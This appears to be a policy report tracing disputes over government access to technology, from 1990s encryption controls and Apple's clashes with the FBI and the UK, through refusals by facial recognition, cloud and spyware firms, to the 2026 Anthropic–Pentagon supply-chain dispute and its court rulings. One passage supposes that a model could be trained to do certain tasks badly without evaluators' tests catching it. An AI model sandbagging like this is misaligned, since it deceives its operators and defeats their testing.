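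The administration gave way in stages. It took civilian encryption off the munitions list in 1996, let companies export 56-bit products without a licence from 1998, and announced in September 1999 that it would drop nearly all limits on retail products. The new rules came out in January 2000 and kept some restrictions on sanctioned countries and foreign governments. But in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many phones and websites to use the old export-grade encryption.

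Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The government told him that under its export rules he had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before he could publish it online. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and a year later a judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit agreed on appeal in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), treating the export rules as a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing.

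*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew its opinion later in 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules. In 2003 a judge dismissed the suit because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat. Another judge had thrown out a similar suit in 1996.

The case's effect on policy is harder to judge. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's encryption committee until 1997, said the papers sent to the president on key escrow never mentioned such lawsuits as material, but he was describing the years before the appeal. The White House announced the end of most export controls four months after Bernstein won that appeal, and a government that expects to lose in court has a reason to change the rules on its own terms. Congress and foreign competition were also pushing for looser controls, so nobody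 can say how much of the change was due to the case.

Companies had won the right to sell strong encryption, but intelligence agencies kept looking for ways to read encrypted data. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe a secret NSA programme to break common encryption and plant weaknesses in commercial products. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in these methods because it had lost the public argument.

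### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by Syed Farook, who with his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the operating system without this protection, so agents could try every passcode. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work.

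Apple had designed the phone so that the company could not read the data. But iPhones accept only software that Apple has signed, so Apple could still weaken the lock. It estimated that this would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks.

Apple refused, arguing that Congress had never given courts the power to make a company break its own product's security, and that police everywhere would want the tool once it existed. It also cited *Bernstein*, reasoning that if code is speech, an order to write code is compelled speech. The Justice Department replied that it was asking about one phone, under a warrant, and that Apple was mainly worried about its brand. Jarvis and Martin also see a commercial motive, because after Snowden's disclosures American companies needed to show foreign customers some independence from Washington.

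During this dispute, a magistrate in New York rejected a similar request in a drug case. In late March, the government withdrew from the California case because an outside party had shown the FBI how to open the phone. No higher court ruled on Apple's arguments, so a future government could try the same thing.

Apple's refusal made little difference to Farook's phone, which the FBI opened without Apple's help about six weeks after the order. It probably mattered more for other phones, because if Apple had written the software, prosecutors with locked iPhones in evidence would have had good reason to ask for it too.

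### The British order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 grants this kind of power. The home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to keep the ability to help when a warrant arrives, if necessary by removing encryption it has applied. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that a company may not reveal such a notice without the home secretary's permission.

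In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice from the British government demanding worldwide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection. This optional setting gives end-to-end encryption to iCloud backups, photos and notes, so Apple has no key to them. Apple withdrew the setting from British users that month. It says it has never built a back door and never will. But in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, the journalist Martin (2026) thinks Apple in effect complied, since people who can't use the setting have only ordinary iCloud encryption, to which Apple holds the keys.

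Apple also challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance complaints. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought a separate claim. The American government objected too. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to what one hears about China. In July a British official told the *Financial Times* that the vice-president was "very annoyed" and that the Home Office would basically have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

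The Home Office reportedly issued another order the next month. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) cites a Privacy International timeline in which this order is thought to cover only British users. Senior British figures told the *Financial Times* that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it.

Apple's first claim lapsed when the circumstances changed, and it brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed that Apple had received a notice, something the government had refused to admit for almost two years. The tribunal has not published the notice or ruled on whether it is lawful, and a full hearing is likely in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the act does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers. A government spokesperson said that decisions about public safety must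 not be made "in the boardrooms of technology companies".

The outcome is split for now. People outside Britain can still use the setting, and the American government probably played a large part in that. New users in Britain can't turn it on. Existing users there will eventually have to turn it off, but as of 19 November Apple had not set a deadline.

### Which of these advantages AI developers have

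Apple's best defence was that it had given up the ability to read its customers' data. Most AI developers have kept that ability. A model on a developer's servers normally has to receive a question in readable form to answer it, so the developer can read it, as Apple can with ordinary iCloud data. A developer can promise to delete conversations quickly, but a court might order it to stop deleting them. Apple runs some of its AI on servers designed so that even its staff can't read users' requests. But Apple writes the software for those servers, so a government could demand a different version, as the FBI did with the iPhone.

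Developers have even less protection when a government wants to change what a model does or who can use it. A developer that hosts its model can't argue that compliance is impossible. Anthropic could obey the export order of June 2026 because its models ran on servers it controlled.

A company that had published its model's weights could not have obeyed an order to withdraw the model. It would have been in a position more like that of Phil Zimmermann, who released the free encryption program PGP in 1991. Customs officials began investigating him in 1993, after the program had spread abroad. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in 1996, but by then neither he nor they could have recalled the copies. Publishing the weights protects a developer from an order to withdraw a model, but it does not help a developer that wants to stop people using its model for surveillance.

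The companies that opposed Clipper had little reason to break with one another, because they all feared losing the same foreign customers. AI developers have a similar shared interest when a rule covers the whole industry, such as a licence for remote access to models, but in a dispute over a single contract, a rival may take the customer. Experts are also less likely to side with AI developers. In 1997 almost a dozen leading cryptographers jointly warned that key recovery would mean "substantial sacrifices in security". Researchers who study the dangers of AI are more divided, and some want governments to have much more control over developers.

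AI developers do have the advantage of foreign revenue. A Brazilian bank that fears losing access to an American model has a reason to buy elsewhere, and it can turn to Chinese open-weight models. The same argument about losing foreign customers helped end the encryption controls, but that took most of a decade, and an AI model loses most of its value within a year. The argument is also less relevant to a dispute over what the American military may do with a model.

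Publicity helped in all these cases. The White House announced Clipper itself, and the FBI's case against Apple got ordinary people talking about encryption, according to Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy*. The British order was meant to stay secret, and American politicians could object in public only after the press reported it. AI developers can campaign against an export rule or a designation that a government has announced, but a secret order for users' data may prevent them from speaking out, as it did Yahoo.

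An American developer might also get the US government's help against a foreign government, as Apple did against Britain. That help depends on what the US government wants at the time, and it seems to have stopped once Americans' data was no longer at stake. In a dispute with the US government itself, the developer would need a foreign government willing and able to pressure the United States, and few could apply as much pressure as the United States applied to Britain.

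## Whether one supplier's refusal matters: surveillance technology

When Qwest refused to help the NSA in 2001, the agency still had AT&T's cooperation. A customer refused by one supplier can try substitution, which means finding another that agrees. Some sellers of facial recognition and cloud storage have turned customers away, and an American agency and a messaging company have tried to restrain a seller of phone spyware. In each case there is some record of what the customers did next.

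### The facial recognition pauses of June 2020

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a string of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database, such as police mugshots. In December 2019 a US federal laboratory published tests of 189 algorithms and found that many produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. During the protests that followed, three large companies announced limits on their sales of the software within four days of each other.

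IBM went first, telling Congress on 8 June 2020 that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition and opposed the use of any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). But it would continue to support existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

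Two days later Amazon stopped police use of its Rekognition software for one year. The company said in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. It made an exception for groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims.

Microsoft followed on 11 June. Its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell facial recognition software to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". He also said Microsoft wasn't supplying any American police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). No American department therefore lost the software because of the promise, though it may have prevented later sales.

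Amazon did have police customers. The ACLU (2020), a civil liberties group, had exposed those sales two years earlier and campaigned against them since. According to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, Access Now, a digital rights group, also credited investors for the pause, as they had voted on proposals about Rekognition at the annual meeting in May. Other campaigners called the pause a "public relations stunt", according to Thorbecke's (2020) *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*.

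The promises lasted longer than those critics expected, but they were narrow. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021 (ACLU of Washington, 2021). In early 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images for things like weapons and nudity. Amazon said this did not break its promise, which covered only face matching. In 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometric system for the British Home Office, including face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the system was neither general-purpose facial recognition nor mass surveillance. Congress did not pass the law that Microsoft was waiting for. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using the OpenAI models on its cloud for facial recognition.

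### Who kept the police supplied

American police could keep using facial recognition because most of them had never bought it from these three companies. Specialist firms such as NEC, Idemia and Rank One already sold it to them. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested a man named Robert Williams after a false match by a system from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company that used algorithms from NEC and Rank One. None of the June announcements affected that system.

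Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, the New York start-up Clearview AI offered police a database of more than three billion pictures copied from Facebook, YouTube and other websites, so officers could search for people who had never had a mugshot taken. *The New York Times* reported in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that the database had grown to 30 billion pictures and that American police had run nearly a million searches. The number of searches is his own figure and hard to check, but it suggests that police could still get facial recognition software despite the pauses.

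Smith had anticipated this. He said the three companies' decisions would be less effective unless others did the same, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*. A simple calculation shows how quickly the number of suppliers matters. Suppose that n other companies could supply the customer, and that each independently refuses with probability r. The chance that all of them refuse is

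P = rⁿ

If each of the other suppliers is 90% likely to refuse (an invented figure), the customer has a 73% chance of finding no supplier when there are three others, 35% when there are ten, and about 0.5% when there are fifty. But companies influence one another, and the same protests influenced all three companies in June 2020, so joint refusals are more likely than this calculation implies. Clearview, however, had no shoppers or office customers to offend, and most of its business was police work.

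A refusal can matter more if the company controls equipment that the customer already uses. Axon, the largest American seller of police body cameras, came out against facial recognition in 2019, as Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition* notes. A police force could buy matching software elsewhere, but it could not easily run it live on Axon's cameras. Axon's refusal probably delayed this use for some years, until the company began a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada, in December 2025.

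There is also an argument that refusing can make things worse, because a company that leaves the market can no longer set conditions on how police use its software. Amazon, for example, advised police to act only on matches in which its software had at least 99% confidence. The argument is stronger if the company enforces its conditions. Amazon's threshold was only advice, and at least one sheriff's office in Oregon said it did not use the threshold.

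### City bans and action against Clearview

A ban applies to the buyer, so it covers every vendor. San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. But *The Washington Post* found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which had a similar ban, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police had done so at least five times without getting a match, and Austin's had received results at least 13 times. These numbers are small for large cities, and if they are anywhere near complete, the bans prevented far more searches than the three companies did.

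In 2020 the ACLU sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires consent before a company collects faceprints, the numbers that identify a face. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed never to sell its database to most private businesses nationwide, and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. The settlement closed off a private market Clearview had begun to explore, but left most of its police business intact. Illinois police could still use other vendors.

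Foreign regulators had mixed results. Clearview left Canada in July 2020 while privacy commissioners were investigating it. Regulators in Italy, France and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no business in the European Union and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. The Dutch regulator also warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview was illegal, which was probably more useful than the fine because the regulator had power over those organisations. Most of Clearview's customers were in the United States, including the federal government.

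### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying agency, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area within Azure, according to *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025). Microsoft said it had no information about the kind of data the unit kept there. The system reportedly could take in "a million calls an hour" and held thousands of terabytes of data in Europe (The Jewish Chronicle, *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over evidence it conducted mass surveillance*). Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to choose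 bombing targets in Gaza and to blackmail or detain people in the West Bank (Human Rights Watch, *Palestine*, 2025).

Some Microsoft staff had been protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military for more than a year. Google staff had similarly protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-imagery contract. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza. In August current and former employees camped on Microsoft's campus near Seattle, and some of them occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of those involved.

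After the press report, Microsoft ordered another review, this time by outsiders, and found evidence for parts of the story. In late September it told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its terms of service and cut off some of the unit's access. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* attributes the decision directly to the investigation. That seems right, because Microsoft had not cut off access during the earlier protests, though the protests may have made the story harder to ignore. Smith told staff that Microsoft does not provide technology for "mass surveillance of civilians", according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*.

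Microsoft cut off "some of its cloud storage and AI services", according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft continued to supply other products to Israel's defence ministry, including for military purposes.

By then the recordings were apparently gone. The *Guardian*'s sources said the unit moved them out of a data centre in the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first report, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not comment. If the sources are right, Microsoft's decision had little effect on the surveillance. The unit had to move a very large archive quickly and may have lost some specialised tools, but storage is a standard product that several companies sell.

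The decision may have had more effect on Microsoft's other customers. They learned that the company would act against a government for breaking its terms, but only after journalists had investigated. Microsoft said it had not looked at the unit's stored content, out of respect for customers' privacy. A company that can't see what its customers do has to rely on leaks to enforce its rules, and a government that wants to avoid such rules can look for a supplier whose staff are less likely to leak.

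### NSO Group

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone without its owner touching anything. NSO did not want to stop selling it, so others tried to restrain the company. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware firm, on a trade blacklist. American companies now need a licence to supply NSO with technology, which officials refuse by default, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The blacklist doesn't restrict NSO's sales of Pegasus, which Israel controls through its own export licences. That same month, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries that could buy Israeli hacking tools from 102 to 37.

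The other restraint came from WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, which sued NSO in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 of its users. A judge found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded a little over $444,000 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages (SecurityWeek). In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million, nine times the compensation, because NSO's conduct was not "particularly egregious" in the legal sense (Chapman, 2025, *US court bars NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp*). The total is now about $4.4 million.

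Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users. This looked like the more serious part of the ruling because, according to SC Media's *Court cuts NSO Group’s damages to Meta by 97%*, NSO had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business". A year later NSO was still in business under new American owners, and it remained on the blacklist.

In June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, saying that WhatsApp had stopped new attempts to trick its users into clicking malicious links, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). Judge Hamilton denied the request on 16 October. According to Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, WhatsApp relied on one of its own engineers, who had linked 23 accounts to NSO, but would not explain his methods in detail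 because it feared that spyware makers would learn to avoid detection. The judge called withholding the details "a calculated risk" and found the evidence insufficient. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 because of a similar concern. A company can therefore win a court order against a spyware maker and still be unable to prove that the order was broken.

Governments that want spyware can buy it from other suppliers. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 entities in 42 countries, including 49 vendors. Most of the others are investors, individuals and related companies. In 2024 the American immigration enforcement agency signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, an NSO competitor founded in Israel. The Biden administration put the contract on hold for a review, and the Trump administration let it go ahead in 2025. The blacklist probably hurt NSO,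 which had large debts and lost a possible American buyer in 2022 after the White House objected. It is much harder to show that fewer people had spyware on their phones as a result.

It is unclear how much control NSO has over Pegasus after a sale. NSO has always said that only its clients operate the program and that it can't see what they collect. On 2 December 2026, Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO's owner had "full access" to what a previous Polish government had gathered with Pegasus. NSO did not respond to requests for comment. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) quotes Amnesty International as saying that NSO's internal documents show that it runs the delivery infrastructure and monitors customers' systems, and that Pegasus needs constant cooperation between vendor and customer. If Amnesty is right, NSO could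 cut off an abusive government much more effectively than a company that sells a finished product, and has less excuse for not doing so.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Local police in China could choose from many vendors. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) identifies 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, of which 1,095 had won at least one public security contract. The paper examines whether police bought the technology in response to unrest, whether it worked, and how the contracts affected the companies. It combines almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that an automated database had identified in news reports.

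Police did buy more after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly a large city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures typical variation). Something else, such as a booming local economy, might have caused both. The economists therefore made a second estimate using only the unrest they could predict from the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but has no obvious connection to police budgets. That estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

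Whether the technology reduced protest is harder to establish, because police bought most of it where protest was already likely. Beraja and colleagues compared how prefectures responded to weather that tends to bring people out. If A is the amount of facial recognition that the local police had already bought, in standard deviations above the average, the effect of such weather on unrest was roughly

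E = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

E is 0.92 in an average prefecture and 0.69, a quarter lower, in one with a standard deviation more facial recognition. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no clear effect, which suggests that the police systems caused the drop, rather than a general taste for new technology. But the estimated drop of 0.23 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.12, and police did not choose at random where to install the systems. The result is good evidence that facial recognition helped suppress protest, but weaker evidence of the size of the effect.

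The contracts also helped the companies that won them. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The company was also three times as likely to start exporting. The contracts probably helped by providing money and access to government data, which a company can reuse in other products. The number of releases is a crude measure of innovation, as the economists acknowledge, because most new products are small improvements.

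No single company could have kept this technology from the Chinese police by refusing to supply it, even if refusing had been safe. Another of the thousand or so suppliers would have taken the contract and gained the data that came with it. The company that refused would have fallen behind the winner, but its output might not have fallen, because the study found no sign that companies without contracts produced less.

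Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, find that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries do, and that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. An earlier version of the paper found no such pattern in purchases of AI from the United States. If an American company turns down an autocratic government, that government may therefore buy from a Chinese company instead. These purchases coincide with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions, but a government becoming more repressive would probably buy more surveillance technology anyway, so it is unclear how much the imports contribute to the decline.

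### When a refusal changes the outcome

In the bargaining model, a refusal hurts a government to the extent that its fallback is worse than the deal it lost. Unit 8200's fallback was another cloud provider. Most American police forces didn't need a fallback in 2020, because their existing vendors had not refused. Ukraine had nothing to replace Starlink with in 2022, when Elon Musk declined to extend the service to Crimea.

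Even a temporary gap can matter if the customer needs the service urgently. A police force can wait six months for a new facial recognition contract without much harm, but an army that loses a service in the middle of an operation can't. The supplier's influence is greatest just after the refusal and fades as the customer signs with another supplier, moves its data and retrains its staff.

A refusal also works better if the customer can't keep what it already has. Microsoft could switch off a service that ran on its own servers, but the unit could take its recordings elsewhere. A police force that had installed a vendor's software on its own machines could keep using it for a while, though without updates.

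Companies can try to make a refusal effective by seeking a law that binds their competitors, as Amazon and Microsoft did when they appealed to Congress. The request also suited them commercially, since a company that gives up a market loses less if its rivals have to give it up too. But it left the decision with legislators, who didn't act. San Francisco's ban didn't depend on vendors' goodwill, though it applied only within the city.

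A refusal can still be worthwhile when another supplier is available. A company may not want to take part in something it thinks is wrong, even if others will, and its staff may leave if it does. Refusals can also draw attention to a practice, though in June 2020 the public was already paying attention and Congress still passed no law.

How many AI models could replace one that a developer withholds depends on the task. Transcribing and searching phone calls doesn't require a frontier model, and a government can download an open-weight one that does it adequately, so no developer can prevent this by refusing. If only the two or three most capable models can do a job, such as finding unknown flaws in a well-defended network, one developer's refusal leaves very few alternatives. If all of their developers refuse, the customer could have to wait until a weaker competitor catches up. Open-weight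 models are some months behind the frontier, so that wait might be less than a year.

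## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the Pentagon could have bought from its other suppliers. Instead it declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. The lawsuits made emails, internal memos and sworn statements public, so the dispute provides unusually good evidence about who sets the terms on which a military uses AI.

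### Claude on classified networks

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

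The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system would choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these exclusions and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

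In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He put this order under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

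### The deadline and the designation

From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. Agreement became harder after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

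Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said many other vendors had never raised them, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

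Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

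The Pentagon prepared the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei what seems to have been a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems.

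Anthropic told the court that the penalty could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million it stood to earn from the contract over two years. Its refusal to drop the exclusions suggests that it valued them very highly or expected a court to block most of the penalty. It may also have thought that giving in would lead some staff to leave.

### The reasons each side gave

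The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in how it used AI, though it said it did not want to do what Anthropic had excluded. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

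Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes the Pentagon's case more calmly. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" creates uncertainty in operations (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Michael gave an example, saying that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but a military planner could reasonably dislike having to phone a supplier during an attack.

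Anthropic's reasons were about reliability and civil liberties. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy some location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

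If Parnell meant what he said, the exclusions would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do. The two sides mainly disagreed about who would decide doubtful cases and what would happen if the rules changed. Under "any lawful use", government lawyers decide what is lawful, unless a court or Congress corrects them. Some limits on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. Anthropic's exclusions would have stayed in force after such a change, which is why the company wanted them and the Pentagon thought them illegitimate.

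The reliability argument is easier to reconcile with civilian control of the military because it concerns what a product can do, which the developer probably knows best. It would also no longer apply if a later model proved reliable enough. The surveillance argument is a judgement about what the law ought to be, and Anthropic has no special standing to make it beyond any seller's freedom to turn down a customer.

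### Whether Anthropic could interrupt an operation

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could "disable" Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Anthropic responded with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the model is on the Pentagon's systems. The model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

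By August the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic had a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case now rested on trust. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In the other court, government lawyer Sharon Swingle spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

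This worry has some basis. Each replacement model behaves as its developer trained it to. Anthropic could not have stopped an operation that was under way, but it could have supplied a more restrictive model the following year, or none at all. The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a model that openly refused military tasks, but they might miss one trained to do certain tasks badly. Nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had considered training a model this way, and any other developer could do it too.

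### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's determination relied on two statutes with similar wording. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review actions under the newer statute, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
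| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who may use it | The defence secretary and other defence officials | Heads of federal agencies |
| Court | Judge Lin's court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
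| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In an early ruling on 26 March, Lin suspended all the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court did not want to make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier while the United States was fighting Iran. But it agreed to hear the case quickly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

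After these rulings, Anthropic could still work for civilian agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. These restrictions were much narrower than those Hegseth had announced in February. Government lawyers had already conceded to Lin's court that the designation in her case, made under the older law, was so narrow that a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

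### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. Lin inferred the motive from the officials' words. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

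The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty until it rejected the contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because the exclusions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised and cleared the company, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

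Hegseth's ultimatum supports the government on this point, because he tied the threat to a contract term and a date. But the government's lawyers weakened their case by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have avoided the penalty by signing.

She also found that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition of a risk, which she thought was aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, not at a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained which milder measures it had considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the Pentagon's rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity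 with Anthropic, but he never withdrew it.

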